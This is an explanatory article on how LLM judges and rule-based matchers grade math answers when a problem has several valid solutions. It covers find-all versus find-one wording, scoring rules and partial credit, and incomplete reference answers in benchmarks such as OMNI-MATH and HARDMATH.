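# How LLM judges grade math answers that give only one of several valid solutions

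## What the judge compares, and how a problem can have several solutions

A math benchmark measures how well a language model solves a fixed set of problems, each stored with a reference answer. The model writes a response to every problem, a grader marks each response correct or incorrect, and the model's score is the share marked correct. In many benchmarks, the grader is also a language model. This LLM judge receives the response and the reference answer and outputs a verdict.

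The comparison is usually easy when a problem has one right value, but some problems have several. The equation x² − x − 6 = 0 holds for x = 3 and x = −2, so a response that gives only "3" is correct but incomplete. Whether it should pass depends on what the problem asked for, and a judge can wrongly pass it or wrongly fail it.

### From response to verdict

*OMNI-MATH* (Gao, Song and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual procedure, applied to a benchmark of 4,428 olympiad-level problems. The judge, OpenAI's GPT-4o, received the problem, the reference answer and the tested model's whole solution. It had to extract the final answer, which models by convention put in a box at the end, and decide whether it meant the same as the reference. It then output TRUE or FALSE with a short justification. It was instructed to treat the reference answer as always correct, disregard the intermediate steps,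 and mark an answer with even a minor mistake as FALSE.

The judge therefore compares two answers instead of solving the problem again. *Hybrid Reinforcement* (2025), a paper on rewards for training models to reason, uses a prompt that tells the judge not to solve the problem and to decide only whether the student's answer is equivalent to the reference. In *KCSAT-ML*, Park, Kim and Kim (2026) used GPT-5 to grade answers to problems from Korea's college entrance examination. They call the task a "narrow equivalence check", such as whether 1/2 and 0.5 denote the same value. Their prompt includes the predicted answer and the correct answer but not the problem, and leaving out the problem matters when it has more than one solution.

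A judge can err by accepting a response that should fail (a false acceptance) or rejecting one that should pass (a false rejection). Both errors can be rare over a whole benchmark. In *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning*, Luong, Hwang and colleagues (2025) compared a judge built on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro with human graders on 800 responses to olympiad problems with short answers. The judge accepted 1 of the 275 responses that the humans had marked wrong and rejected 8 of the 525 that they had marked right. Gao and colleagues found that GPT-4o agreed with human annotators on 98% of a sample of 100 responses.

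These figures pool all the problems in each sample, so if only a few problems have several solutions, a judge could grade those badly and still score this well. The check by Park and colleagues is even less informative on this point, because it used problems whose answer is a single integer, which leaves no second solution to omit. On those problems, their judge agreed with exact matching rules on 99.31% of the runs from which the rules could recover an answer.

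### Why benchmarks turned to language models as graders

The simplest grader compares two strings, so it fails when one response reads "35" and another "the answer is 35". A symbolic matcher parses both answers into mathematical expressions, often with the Python library SymPy, and tests whether they are equal. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, measured how well three widely used rule-based checkers of this sort perform. They used GPT-4o's labels as the standard, after comparing them with human judgments on 1,000 examples. More than 99% of the answers that the checkers accepted were correct, but the checkers recognised only 86% of the correct responses on average, and 78% on one of the harder datasets. They failed to match pairs such as 0.5π and 90°, or "3 hours" and "180 minutes". They also missed a larger share of correct responses from stronger models.

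A benchmark can avoid this difficulty by keeping only problems whose answers a program can parse, but Luong and colleagues object that this limits the kinds of questions it can include. At olympiad level, the restriction would exclude many problems. In a random sample of 200 problems, Gao and colleagues counted 148 whose answer was a number, a single formula or a tuple. After filtering and hand-checking the full benchmark, they judged 2,821 of the 4,428 problems suitable for rule-based grading.

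Matchers handle some kinds of answers badly, including those with several solutions. In one case from *Hybrid Reinforcement*, the reference is two lists of numbers, (1, 7, 103, 105) and (3, 5, 101, 107). The response gives both lists, but in the opposite order and in separate boxes. Math-Verify, an open-source matcher from Hugging Face, rejected this complete answer, while OpenAI's model o3 accepted it. In the same comparison, however, o3 also gave credit to a partly complete set.

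Some grading pipelines still use matchers alongside a judge. *Self-Retrospection Distillation* (2026) grades mathematics symbolically and uses a judge only where the reference answer is a free-form description that no matcher can verify. *Evaluating SageMath-Augmented LLM Agents for Computational and Experimental Mathematics* (2026) sends its judge the answers that a SymPy-based check has marked incorrect. The judge may then credit a different ordering or an equivalent form of the same solution set, but must refuse credit for "missing/extra solutions". In a pipeline like this, an answer that lists several solutions probably reaches the judge more often than a plain number does, because the matcher can fail on it in more ways.

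### How a problem comes to have several solutions

The solution set of a problem, S, contains all the values or objects that satisfy its conditions. The response set, R, contains the solutions that a response gives as its final answer. For x² − x − 6 = 0 over the real numbers, S = {3, −2}, and the response "3" has R = {3}. A value that appears in the working but not in the final answer does not belong to R.

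The most familiar problems with several solutions are equations with several roots. For example, x² − x − 6 = 0 can be written as (x − 3)(x + 2) = 0, so x can be 3 or −2. When a problem has more unknowns, each solution is a tuple with one value per unknown. Gao and colleagues show a problem that asks for all nonnegative integer solutions (x, y, z, w) of 2^x·3^y − 5^z·7^w = 1. The four solutions are (1, 0, 0, 0), (3, 0, 0, 1), (1, 1, 1, 0) and (2, 2, 1, 1). The tested model listed them in a different order from the reference, and GPT-4o accepted the answer.

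Sometimes the solutions depend on a parameter. For real x, the equation ax = a has the single solution x = 1 when a is not zero. When a = 0, the equation becomes 0 = 0 and every real number solves it. Someone who divides both sides by a and writes x = 1 has missed this second case. A complete answer has to cover both, and a missing case is harder to spot than a missing number in a list.

When a problem has infinitely many solutions, a complete response has to give a formula instead of a list. For example, the solutions of sin x = 0 are x = kπ for every integer k, and "0, π, 2π" leaves out infinitely many of them. Equivalent formulas can look different because the letters in them are arbitrary. In another case from *Hybrid Reinforcement*, the reference describes a family of functions f(x) = ax + b, with conditions on a and b, and the response gives f(n) = cn + d, with the conditions worded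 differently. Math-Verify rejected the response and o3 accepted it.

Other problems let the solver choose which example to give. *MathConstruct* (Balunović, Dekoninck et al., 2025) contains 121 competition problems that require the solver to construct a mathematical object. In 56 of them, any object that meets the constraints will do; another 18 come from problems that ask for all such objects. One problem asks for an n × n matrix of rank at most 3 with zeros on the main diagonal and positive numbers everywhere else. The matrix with (i − j)² in row i and column j works, because expanding (i − j)² as i² − 2ij + j² expresses the matrix as a sum of three matrices of rank one. Doubling every entry gives another valid matrix, which for n ≥ 2 differs from the first everywhere off the diagonal. A judge that compared one with the other would find them different and reject a valid response. *MathConstruct*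 avoids this by using a short program to check whether each construction meets the conditions, without comparing it to a reference answer.

The number of acceptable answers can also depend on how a benchmark adapts a problem. The collection of Balunović and colleagues and the benchmark of Gao and colleagues both include the same problem from the 2022 International Mathematical Olympiad. Gao and colleagues store the bound 2n(n − 1) + 1 as the one correct answer, while Balunović and colleagues ask for an object that attains the bound.

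### Several parts and several notations

An answer with several components differs from an answer with several solutions. *UGMathBench* (2025), a benchmark of 5,062 undergraduate problems, labels its answers by type, which helps distinguish the two. Some problems have a single answer, while others have an ordered list, such as the coordinates of a point, or an unordered list, such as the solutions of an equation.

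The system x + y = 5 and x − y = 1 has only one solution, the pair (3, 2), so S has one member. The response "x = 3" gives half of that solution, and it would be incomplete even if the problem said "find one" instead of "find all". The same goes for a question in several parts. "Find the sum and the product of the roots of x² − x − 6 = 0" requires two numbers, 1 for the sum and −6 for the product, so a response that gives only the sum is incomplete. An answer like "3, −2" could be two solutions of an equation or the coordinates of one point, and the judge needs the problem to tell which.

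Notation causes the opposite confusion by making one answer look like two. In a problem from Gao and colleagues about positive integers m, the reference answer was m ≠ 1, the tested model wrote m ≥ 2, and GPT-4o accepted the response. The two conditions are equivalent only because the problem restricts m to positive integers, which the reference answer leaves out. Luong and colleagues give a similar pair, "all real numbers except −4" and (−∞, −4) ∪ (−4, ∞). In both examples S is infinite and each expression covers all of it. The number of expressions in a response is therefore a poor guide to the number of solutions. For the quadratic, the single expression "x = (1 ± 5)/2" gives both roots.

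### One response under three wordings

A find-all problem requires the whole solution set, while any one member of the set is enough to answer a find-one problem. The quadratic can be written as either type, and adding a condition can also reduce its solution set to one member.

| Wording | Solution set | What answers the problem | Response "3" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find all real x with x² − x − 6 = 0 | {3, −2} | both roots | fails |
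| Find a real x with x² − x − 6 = 0 | {3, −2} | either root | passes |
| Find the positive x with x² − x − 6 = 0 | {3} | the number 3 | passes |

Under the first wording, "3" is valid but incomplete, because it leaves out at least one solution. Under the second, it is fully correct. Under the third, −2 is no longer a solution, because "positive" is one of the conditions that define S.

Suppose the benchmark stores "3, −2" as the reference answer for both of the first two wordings, and the judge receives only the reference and the response. Its input is then the same in both cases. Outputting "correct" would be a false acceptance on the find-all problem, and outputting "incorrect" would be a false rejection on the find-one problem, so no judge can reliably get both right from that input. The prompt that Park and colleagues used also gives the judge only the reference and the response. This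 probably did little harm, since 227 of the 339 problems they graded have an integer as the answer, but the prompt would be a poor choice for a benchmark that mixes find-all and find-one problems.

Storing a single solution does not remove the difficulty. If the reference for the find-one problem is "3", a judge that only compares the two answers will reject the equally valid response "−2". If the judge also sees the problem, it could substitute −2 into the equation and find that it holds, but this check goes beyond comparing answers, and a prompt that forbids solving the problem may discourage it.

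## Deciding what counts as correct: every solution, any one, or partial credit

Whoever sets up a judge has to decide whether each problem requires the whole solution set or only one member of it before the judge compares any answers. They also have to decide how to turn the response set R and the solution set S into a mark. This scoring rule depends on what the problem requires, because a rule that suits "find all" gives wrong marks on "find one".

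### Reading the demand from the wording

These steps sort a problem into one type or the other.

1. Identify what kind of thing the answer is. "How many real roots does x² − x − 6 = 0 have?" and "What is the sum of its roots?" both depend on the two roots, but the answer to each is a single number (2 and 1).
2. Work out S from every condition in the problem, including the number system. The equation x³ = 1 has one real solution and three complex ones, so the response "1" is complete over the real numbers and incomplete over the complex numbers.
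3. Count the members of S. If there is only one, the type makes no difference, because the only valid answer is also the complete one.
4. If S has several members, look for words that fix how many the problem requires. "All", "every" and "for which values" make it a find-all problem. "A", "any", "an example of" and "a possible value" make it a find-one problem.
5. If the problem has no such words, apply a default chosen before grading starts, and keep a record of the problems that needed it.

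A question can also specify how many solutions are required. "Find three integer solutions of x + y = 10" requires any three different pairs. In "Find two numbers whose sum is 10 and whose product is 21", however, "two" refers to the parts of a single solution, 3 and 7.

Whether an answer includes every solution can depend on the number system, which is easy to overlook. *HARDMATH* (Fan, Martinson and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of applied mathematics problems, includes problems that require approximations to "all roots" of polynomials such as εx³ + x² − 1, where ε is positive and either very small or very large. For large ε, one tested model gave the single real root and set the two complex roots aside as outside the scope of the question. It lost credit because the question had not limited the roots to real numbers. With that limit, its answer would have been complete for large ε.

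Some common wordings of find-all problems contain none of the words in step 4. "Solve x² − x − 6 = 0" is one, because solving an equation conventionally means finding all its solutions. "Determine the values of x" is another, because "the values" means all the values that satisfy the conditions, though there may not be more than one.

"Find x" is harder to classify because the letter x doesn't indicate how many values the unknown can take. In an algebra exercise, "Find x if x² = 9" normally calls for both 3 and −3. If x is the length of a side, −3 is not a solution, and step 2 has already removed the difficulty. But "Find integers x and y such that 3x + 5y = 1" could still call for one pair or all of them. One valid pair is (2, −1), and the full solution set is x = 2 + 5t, y = −1 − 3t for every integer t. One pair might be enough in a lesson on Euclid's algorithm, while students would need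 to give the whole family in a lesson on solving equations in integers.

"Find the value of x" implies that x has exactly one value. If two values are valid, the problem is probably missing a condition, and fixing the problem is better than arguing about how to grade it.

For equations and inequalities, requiring every solution is a sensible default because "solve" usually means finding them all. A judge that follows this default will wrongly reject some answers when the problem's author wanted only one solution. A reference answer with several values makes it more likely that all of them are required, but does not prove it, since some benchmarks list alternatives, any one of which is acceptable. Adding "all" or "one" to the problem removes the doubt, but scores on the reworded problem may not be comparable with older ones.

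### Five scoring rules

In the formulas below, R ∩ S contains the members R and S share, R ∪ S contains everything in either set, and |S| is the number of members of S.

- Set equality passes a response if R = S.
- Membership passes it if R is not empty and R ⊆ S, which means that everything in R is also in S.
- Overlap passes it if R ∩ S is not empty.
- Recall gives it a score of |R ∩ S| / |S|, the share of the solutions that the response contains.
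- The Jaccard score is |R ∩ S| / |R ∪ S|, which also falls when the response adds wrong values.

For x² − x − 6 = 0, with S = {3, −2}, the rules give these results:

| Response set R | Set equality | Membership | Overlap | Recall | Jaccard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| {3} | fail | pass | pass | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| {3, −2} | pass | pass | pass | 1 | 1 |
| {3, 5} | fail | fail | pass | 1/2 | 1/3 |

Set equality is the right rule for find-all problems and membership is right for find-one problems, but overlap suits neither. Overlap passes the answer {3, 5} because 3 is a root, even though substituting 5 into the equation gives 25 − 5 − 6 = 14. Membership fails the answer because 5 is not a root. Under overlap, a model could list several guesses and get full credit if one was right. A grading script can apply overlap by accident, for example if it compares the values one by one and stops at the first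 match.

Guessing can also inflate recall. A response that lists every integer from −10 to 10 contains both roots, so its recall is 1, while its Jaccard score is only 2/21. Neither score works for a problem that asks for only one solution. "3" fully answers "Find a real root", but it would get half marks under either score.

Partial credit cannot be based on the fraction of solutions found when the solution set S is infinite. For sin x = 0, the response "0, π, 2π" contains three of infinitely many solutions, and no ordinary fraction describes that share. Set equality and membership still work because they do not depend on counting. The response "x = 2kπ for every integer k" passes membership because all these values are solutions, but it fails set equality because it omits the odd multiples of π.

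A problem with no solutions needs separate treatment. Because S is empty, no response can pass the membership test, and recall is undefined (0/0). Set equality correctly passes the response "there are no solutions", but a blank response also has an empty R, so the grader has to tell the two apart.

### Correctness and completeness

Set equality combines two claims that Yin (2026), in *Grading the Graders*, treats separately. Write P(x) for "x satisfies the conditions of the problem". The claims are then:

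- Correctness: P(c) holds for every c in R. This is the same as R ⊆ S.
- Completeness: for every x, if P(x) holds, then x is in R. This is the same as S ⊆ R.

Neither claim implies the other. For the quadratic, {3} is correct but not complete, {3, −2, 5} is complete but not correct, and {3, 5} is neither. A blank response counts as correct in this sense because it contains no wrong value, so membership also requires R to have at least one member.

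Substitution can show that an answer is correct, but not that it includes every solution. If an equation has roots 3 and −2 and a response gives only 3, substitution confirms 3 but misses the omission of −2, because it tests only the values in the response. Yin encountered this with a problem in which the correct values of a parameter a were 0 and 2. The system under test gave only a = 2, and the substitution check passed it. Solving the equation with a computer algebra program and comparing its solutions with those in the response exposes the omission.

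Testing more points does not solve the problem either. In a run of 20 problems, Yin's check tested the conditions at a limited number of points and wrongly passed three answers. In each case, the tested points missed the omitted value or the gap inside an interval. The run was small, but any check that tests a finite sample of points can miss something.

Substituting the answer into the problem can be enough to grade a find-one problem, but for a find-all problem the grader needs either the complete solution set or a proof that no other solutions exist.

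### Equivalence has to cover the whole answer

Many judges are told to decide whether a response is equivalent to the reference answer. On a problem that requires every solution, this works only if the judge compares the complete answers. If the reference is "3, −2", a response of "3" matches one of the solutions but is not equivalent to the full answer.

Two statements are equivalent if each implies the other. The complete answer to the quadratic is "x = 3 or x = −2". The statement "x = 3" implies the complete answer, but the complete answer does not imply "x = 3", since x could be −2. A judge that checks only whether the given answer implies the complete one will therefore accept an incomplete answer.

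Researchers use the same two-way test to compare the meanings of ordinary sentences. Ilia and Aziz (2026), in *A Tale of Two Error Categories*, study methods for estimating a language model's uncertainty about its answers. One method groups sampled answers by meaning, putting two answers together only if each entails the other.

Even an answer that is mathematically equivalent to the correct one can be wrong if the question requires a particular form. *CompassVerifier* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a paper about training models to grade answers, gives the example of a question that requires a simplified expression. The expression 2x + 3x equals 5x, but it does not answer "Simplify 2x + 3x".

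When a problem asks for any one solution, requiring the response to be equivalent to the reference answer is too strict, because other answers can also be valid. The response is correct if it satisfies the problem's conditions.

### What a list in the reference answer means

A reference answer often contains several entries with nothing to say how they relate. The same punctuation can carry very different meanings:

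| Reference answer | Problem | What the entries are | What should pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3, −2 | Find all real x with x² − x − 6 = 0 | solutions, all required | both values |
| 3, −2 | Find a real x with x² − x − 6 = 0 | solutions, any one sufficient | either value |
| 3, −2 | Give the coordinates of the point P | parts of one answer | both values, in this order |
| 1/2, 0.5 | What is the probability of heads? | two notations for one value | either form |

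Liu and colleagues have rules for when a response must give every solution and when any one is enough. Their annotators labelled responses as correct, incorrect or invalid and explained each decision. From these explanations, the researchers drew up more than 30 patterns that describe where graders go wrong and what the verdict should be. In one pattern, the reference lists several candidate answers but the question does not require all of them, so a response that gives one is correct. In another, the question "explicitly" requires several answers, so a response that gives only one is incorrect.

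For the response "3", these rules give the same verdict as membership when the problem asks for one solution, and the same verdict as set equality when it asks for all of them. They are ambiguous for "Solve x² − x − 6 = 0", which by convention requires both roots but does not explicitly ask for them. An annotator who takes "explicitly" literally would pass "3", while one who follows the convention would fail it. Since Liu and colleagues also used the patterns to train their grading model, how annotators read such cases could affect the model's verdicts.

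The paper's main text gives a looser rule. When a question has several valid answers and the reference lists them, a response that matches any one of them is correct, with no exception for questions that require them all. Someone who applied only this rule would pass "3" on the find-all problem. The rule also doesn't specify how to grade {3, 5}, which matches one listed answer and adds a wrong one, though read literally it is the overlap rule.

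When a question asks for an expression that meets certain simple conditions, a response that differs from the reference is still correct if it meets all of them. This criterion is membership in S itself, which matters because the reference for a find-one problem may contain only some of the valid answers.

For factual questions, matching one entry in the reference is often enough. A question about who wrote *Tom Sawyer* might have "Mark Twain" and "Samuel Clemens" as references, and either one fully answers it because both names refer to the same person. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of 6,000 factual questions, includes a similar example in its instructions to the judge. The question asks for an episode of a television series, the reference contains both its number and its title, and a response that gives either is correct. A judge that applied this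 rule to "x = 3, x = −2" would treat two different roots as equivalent answers.

Studies of question answering also use scoring rules that would cause false acceptances on find-all problems. Ilia and Aziz surveyed 67 papers on uncertainty in text generation and recorded how each decided whether a response was correct. One of them, *MAQA* (2025), used precision for questions with several correct answers. Precision is |R ∩ S| / |R|, the share of the response that is right, so {3} scores 1 against {3, −2} despite the missing root. Another, *UAlign* (2025), accepted a response if it contained the reference or the reference contained it, so "3" would match "3, −2".

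People also disagree more when a question is ambiguous. Ilia and Aziz had two annotators judge one model's answers against sets of reference answers. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. Kappa was 0.88 on ordinary trivia questions and 0.75 on questions selected for being ambiguous. Ambiguity is a plausible cause of the gap, but the questions came from two datasets that may differ in other ways.

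A benchmark can avoid much of this trouble by storing a label, such as "all required" or "any one sufficient", with the list of solutions. The label also helps when the judge is given the problem but the wording is unclear.

### Credit for part of the solution set

Partial credit records differences between answers that a pass-or-fail mark does not. A model that finds four of eight roots has done better than one that finds none, but both fail under a rule that requires set equality.

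Fan and colleagues give credit for each root. Their judge, GPT-4o, compares the response with the answer key separately for small and large ε. Each part is scored by the fraction of roots that match, and the final score is the average of the two parts. In one example, the polynomial εx⁸ + x⁴ − 1 has eight roots for small ε. Four are approximately 1, −1, i and −i, and the other four grow without limit as ε shrinks. The tested model gave only the first four, so it received 0.5 for this part, equal to its recall (the fraction of correct roots it found).

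These gradings also showed how GPT-4's errors on root-finding problems changed when the prompt included worked examples. Without examples, its most common mistake was to keep only the leading term of the polynomial. That mistake became much rarer with five examples, and the remaining errors more often involved missing cases or complex roots. A pass-or-fail score would partly hide this improvement, because the model followed more of the method but still gave incomplete answers.

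School exams have long given partial credit, but not always by counting solutions. In *CHECK-MAT*, Khrulev (2025) tested how well models grade handwritten solutions from the Russian Unified State Exam, using 122 that human experts had scored. One task asks for all values of *a* for which the equation √(3x² + 2ax + 1) = x² + ax + 1 has exactly three distinct roots.

Squaring both sides and simplifying gives x²(x + a + 1)(x + a − 1) = 0, so the possible roots are 0, 1 − a and −1 − a. The right-hand side of the original equation must not be negative, which requires −2 ≤ a ≤ 2. Two of the roots coincide when a = 1 or a = −1, so these values drop out. The answer is therefore [−2, −1) ∪ (−1, 1) ∪ (1, 2]. The official criteria for this problem award up to four points:

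| Points | What the solution achieves |
|---|---|
| 4 | the correct answer, with justification |
| 3 | correct reasoning, but the set lacks a = −2, a = 2 or both |
| 2 | correct reasoning that leads to the interval from −2 to 2, with or without its endpoints; or a wrong answer caused by a computational error, with every step carried out properly |
| 1 | the three possible roots, and a correct reduction of the problem to checking them |
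| 0 | none of these |

An expert and OpenAI's o4-mini both gave one student's solution two points. According to o4-mini's analysis, the student found the right bounds on a but left the interval [−2, −1) out of the final answer. The student lost half the points for omitting a quarter of the solution set's total length. A student who omits only the endpoints −2 and 2 still loses one point, even though the endpoints have no length. The criteria therefore measure how far the student's reasoning got, which neither recall nor a Jaccard score can measure.

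They are also more lenient about endpoints than a strict benchmark would be. Under Liu and colleagues' rules, an answer is incorrect if it differs from the reference on whether an interval includes its endpoints.

### Reasons to keep a strict pass or fail

A find-all problem asks for every solution, and an incomplete set may be useless. For example, someone looking for the lowest point of a curve might solve an equation to find every place where the curve could turn. If they miss the solution that gives the lowest point, their final answer will be wrong.

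Averages of partial credit can also hide large differences between models. Suppose one model gives both roots on half of a set of quadratics and only wrong values on the rest, while another gives exactly one root on every quadratic. Both have an average recall of 0.5. Under set equality, the first scores 50% and the second scores zero, which matters to a user who needs complete answers.

The penalty for omitting a solution is also somewhat arbitrary. An answer that leaves out one root loses half the credit when there are two roots and an eighth when there are eight, even if the missing root was equally hard to find in both cases.

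Partial credit gives a judge more ways to be inconsistent. In the example from Fan and colleagues where the tested model gave only the real root, it had found one of the three roots for large ε. Credit in proportion to the matching roots would have been 1/3, but the answer received 0.5. Such errors may largely cancel out over many problems. When humans checked a subset of GPT-4o's gradings, their corrections changed the average score on root-finding problems by at most 0.07 for any model and prompting method, though individual answers could still have received the wrong marks.

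Scores on the Russian exam varied more widely. Of the seven models Khrulev tested, o4-mini agreed best with the experts, but its score matched theirs exactly on only 56.56% of the solutions, even when it had the correct final answer. On the solution that the expert gave two points, five models also awarded two, one awarded four and one awarded none. The models had to read handwriting and assess whole solutions, so these results probably overstate how hard it is to give partial credit for a short typed answer.

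A third label can preserve some information about incomplete answers without giving them credit. Jackson and colleagues have their judge label answers correct, partially correct, incorrect or not attempted. The "partially correct" label is for answers at the wrong level of detail, such as 25 when the reference is 24.8, not for lists with a missing member. Partially correct answers get no credit in the accuracy score, which is the number of correct answers divided by the number of questions. In the main index, a correct answer adds a point, an incorrect one subtracts a point, and a partially correct one does neither.

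A math benchmark could treat incomplete answers the same way. Suppose a model gives 60 complete answers, 15 incomplete answers and 25 wrong answers to 100 find-all problems. The benchmark would report 60% accuracy and list the 15 incomplete answers separately. If each incomplete answer instead earned half credit, the score would rise to 67.5%, and a reader could no longer tell how many problems the model had fully solved.

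For most benchmarks, a separate "incomplete" label is the better choice because it keeps the main score easy to interpret and still shows which answers are missing solutions. The judge must distinguish {3}, which is incomplete, from {3, 5}, which contains an error. The label applies only to problems that ask for every solution.

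## Checking that the reference answer is itself complete

Set equality and membership tests compare a response with the solution set S, but a judge usually has only a reference answer that someone copied from a contest page, worked out by hand or had a model write. If the reference for a find-all problem leaves out a solution, a judge can compare the response with it correctly and still give the wrong verdict.

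### Four pairs out of infinitely many

One problem in the olympiad benchmark of Gao and colleagues asks for all pairs of positive integers (m, n) for which mn − 1 divides m² + n². The reference answer lists only (2, 1), (3, 1), (1, 2) and (1, 3). Ballon, Algaba and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Saturate When The Model Gets Smarter Than The Judge*, point out that (9, 2) is also a solution. The pair (2, 9) also works, because 2·9 − 1 = 17 divides 2² + 9² = 85.

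The four listed pairs are exactly the solutions in which one of the numbers is 1. If n = 1, the quotient is (m² + 1)/(m − 1) = m + 1 + 2/(m − 1). This is a whole number only when m − 1 divides 2, so m is 2 or 3, and the quotient is 5 in both cases.

Each of these solutions leads to others. A pair with quotient 5 satisfies m² − 5mn + n² + 5 = 0. For a fixed n, this is a quadratic in m whose roots add up to 5n and multiply to n² + 5. If m is one root, the other is 5n − m, which is also a positive integer. The equation is symmetric in m and n, so (n, 5n − m) is also a solution. Repeating this step from (1, 2) gives (2, 9), (9, 43), (43, 206) and so on without end. Starting from (1, 3) gives another infinite sequence, beginning with (3, 14) and (14, 67).

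The quotient can only be 5. Suppose some pair has quotient k, and among all such pairs choose one with the smallest m + n, taking m ≥ n. The two numbers cannot be equal, because n² − 1 would then divide 2. The same quadratic argument gives a second pair with (n² + k)/m in place of m. Since m + n is as small as possible, (n² + k)/m is at least m, so k ≥ m² − n² ≥ m + n. But when n is 2 or more, (m² + n²)/(mn − 1) is smaller than m + n. Therefore n = 1 and k = 5.

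The complete answer, which OpenAI's GPT-5 gave, is every pair of positive integers (m, n) with m² + n² = 5(mn − 1). This equation covers every solution, though a strict examiner might want a rule for generating the pairs instead.

The judge, GPT-5 mini, wrongly rejected the answer because its instructions were to treat the faulty reference as correct, and an equation with infinitely many solutions does not match a list of four. Omni-Judge, a small grading model from the makers of the original benchmark, accepted the answer, but Ballon and colleagues note that it did so for the wrong reasons.

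The same reference would also cause a false acceptance. A model that tried only n = 1 would answer with the four pairs. That answer omits infinitely many solutions but matches the reference exactly, so a judge that follows its instructions would accept it. This is an inference from the instructions, and Ballon and colleagues did not observe it.

In factual question answering, an incomplete reference mostly causes judges to reject correct answers. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026) reports that, on 624 answers, judges working from references rejected 66 correct answers and accepted 5 wrong ones, mostly where the references were incomplete. It concludes that a grader can trust a match with the reference. That is reasonable when any one correct answer is enough, but when a problem asks for every solution, a response can match an incomplete reference and omit the same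 solutions.

### Why the known cases give no overall rate

Two mathematicians examined 100 of the 338 cases in which GPT-5 mini and Omni-Judge disagreed about an answer from GPT-5. They found 11 wrong or incomplete reference answers and 3 ill-posed problems.

The 11% comes from a sample of the problems on which the judges disagreed, so it is not the share of faulty references in the whole benchmark. GPT-5 answered 4,181 problems, and the mathematicians did not examine the 3,843 on which the judges agreed. If the sample is typical of the 338 disagreements, about 37 of them have a faulty reference. That would be 0.9% of all 4,181 problems, plus an unknown number among the 3,843. The 11 cases include both wrong and incomplete references, so at most 11 are missing a solution.

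Sampling disagreements is also a poor way to find the references that cause false acceptances. The mn − 1 problem was sampled because GPT-5 gave more solutions than the reference. If GPT-5 had given only the reference's four pairs, both judges would probably have accepted the answer, and nobody would have checked the problem again.

Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Solving Every Step Is Not Enough*, confirmed by hand ten defective references among 354 problems from NuminaMath, a public math collection. One reference gave a solution with x = 15/2 and left out the second solution, (3/2, 1/2). Others contained damaged text. One cut off a list that should have ended as n ∈ {2, 3}, and another had "\1" in place of "x = ±1".

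These ten can't be used to estimate a rate either, because the researchers built the set from problems that one model had failed in all eight attempts. A wrong reference makes correct answers look like failures, so this filter tends to keep problems with wrong references. The effect also misled two raters, who had classed the problem with the missing solution as a real failure to combine reasoning steps. When the researchers later gave two other models the intermediate results and graded the answers by hand, each model gave the full answer in seven of eight attempts.

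### Whether the judge notices

In *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats*, Yeadon, Hardy and colleagues (2026) tested whether a strong judge would spot a bad reference and overrule it. They used 1,151 school and textbook physics questions that GPT-3.5 had answered. Five models marked every answer with no solution, with the official solution and with a false one. DeepSeek-V3.2, which was also one of the five judges, produced the false solutions by changing the official answer, for example by flipping its sign, doubling its main value or shifting it by a factor of ten. The judges had instructions to compare the answer strictly with the solution provided, but also to credit a correct alternative method.

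The researchers then compared the judges' marks with those of three human markers. Averaged across the five models, the judges' marks differed from the human marks by 12.7% of the available marks when the judges had no solution, 8.3% when they had the official solution and 31.6% when they had the false one. On the 652 answers that the humans had given full marks, judges with the false solution withheld between about 29% and 60% of the marks, depending on the model. On five questions worth several marks each, all five judges gave zero to a fully correct answer.

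Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Against the Reference*, found that some judges overrule the reference. They replaced the references for factual questions with wrong answers and counted a verdict as right if it followed the replacement. When the replacement was a random name or term of the same type, GPT-4o's accuracy on science questions fell from 98.5% to 49.8%, while GPT-5's fell only from 97.6% to 95.3%. Plausible replacements lowered GPT-4o's accuracy less, to 77.1%.

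An incomplete list of solutions is closer to a plausible replacement than to a random one, because every solution in it is correct. A judge would have to search for another pair to find the fault in "(2, 1), (3, 1), (1, 2), (1, 3)". A capable judge told to trust the reference will therefore probably accept this one. This is an inference, since neither study tested incomplete lists.

Encouraging the judge to overrule the reference is risky, because it will also overrule correct references whenever its own answer is wrong. Checking the reference before grading starts is safer.

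### Why lists written by models leave things out

Models increasingly write answer keys as well as use them. In *Judging Is Not Enumerating*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared how well a model recognises the members of a set with how well it lists them. In one experiment, they gave the model 15 English words and a simple rule, such as "contains a double letter" or "has at least 8 letters". The listing task was to write down every word that satisfied the rule, and the judging task was to answer yes or no for one word at a time. A program determined the correct set, so the results did not depend on another model's judgment.

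The scores below are F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, where 1 is perfect.

| Model | Judging one word at a time | Listing all the words |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.60 | 0.26 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.77 | 0.48 |
| GPT-5.1, reasoning off | 0.93 | 0.67 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, reasoning off | 0.96 | 0.88 |
| GPT-5.1, reasoning on | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, reasoning on | 1.00 | 0.96 |

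All the models were worse at listing when they had to answer immediately. Reasoning nearly closed the gap, probably because it let the model apply the rule to each word in turn. Writing the rule as a short program also worked, with three Qwen models scoring between 0.98 and 1.00 when a computer ran their code over the words.

In another of their tasks, which is closer to a math answer key, Qwen2.5-14B listed the whole numbers that satisfied conditions such as "between 20 and 80 and divisible by 3 or by 5". Its lists contained 92.6% of the correct numbers, and 98.7% of the numbers in them were correct, so it left out correct numbers much more often than it included wrong ones. A current model with reasoning would probably do better on conditions this simple, but olympiad problems seldom have a short range of candidates to check.

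Missing members are also hard to find in review. Chen and colleagues took 240 sets of synonyms from the dictionary database WordNet and gave models each set in three versions: intact, with two wrong words added, and with two valid words removed. The models had to name any words to delete or add. Qwen2.5-14B caught 86% of the wrong words but recovered only 15% of the missing ones. The 72B model recovered 38%, but it also proposed an average of more than five additions per intact set.

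WordNet omits some synonyms, so the researchers repeated the test with the 15-word lists, giving GPT-5.1 all the candidates. It proposed many changes even to intact lists. After subtracting those false alarms, its detection rate was 30 percentage points for wrong words and 9 for missing words. The 9-point rate was not clearly different from zero.

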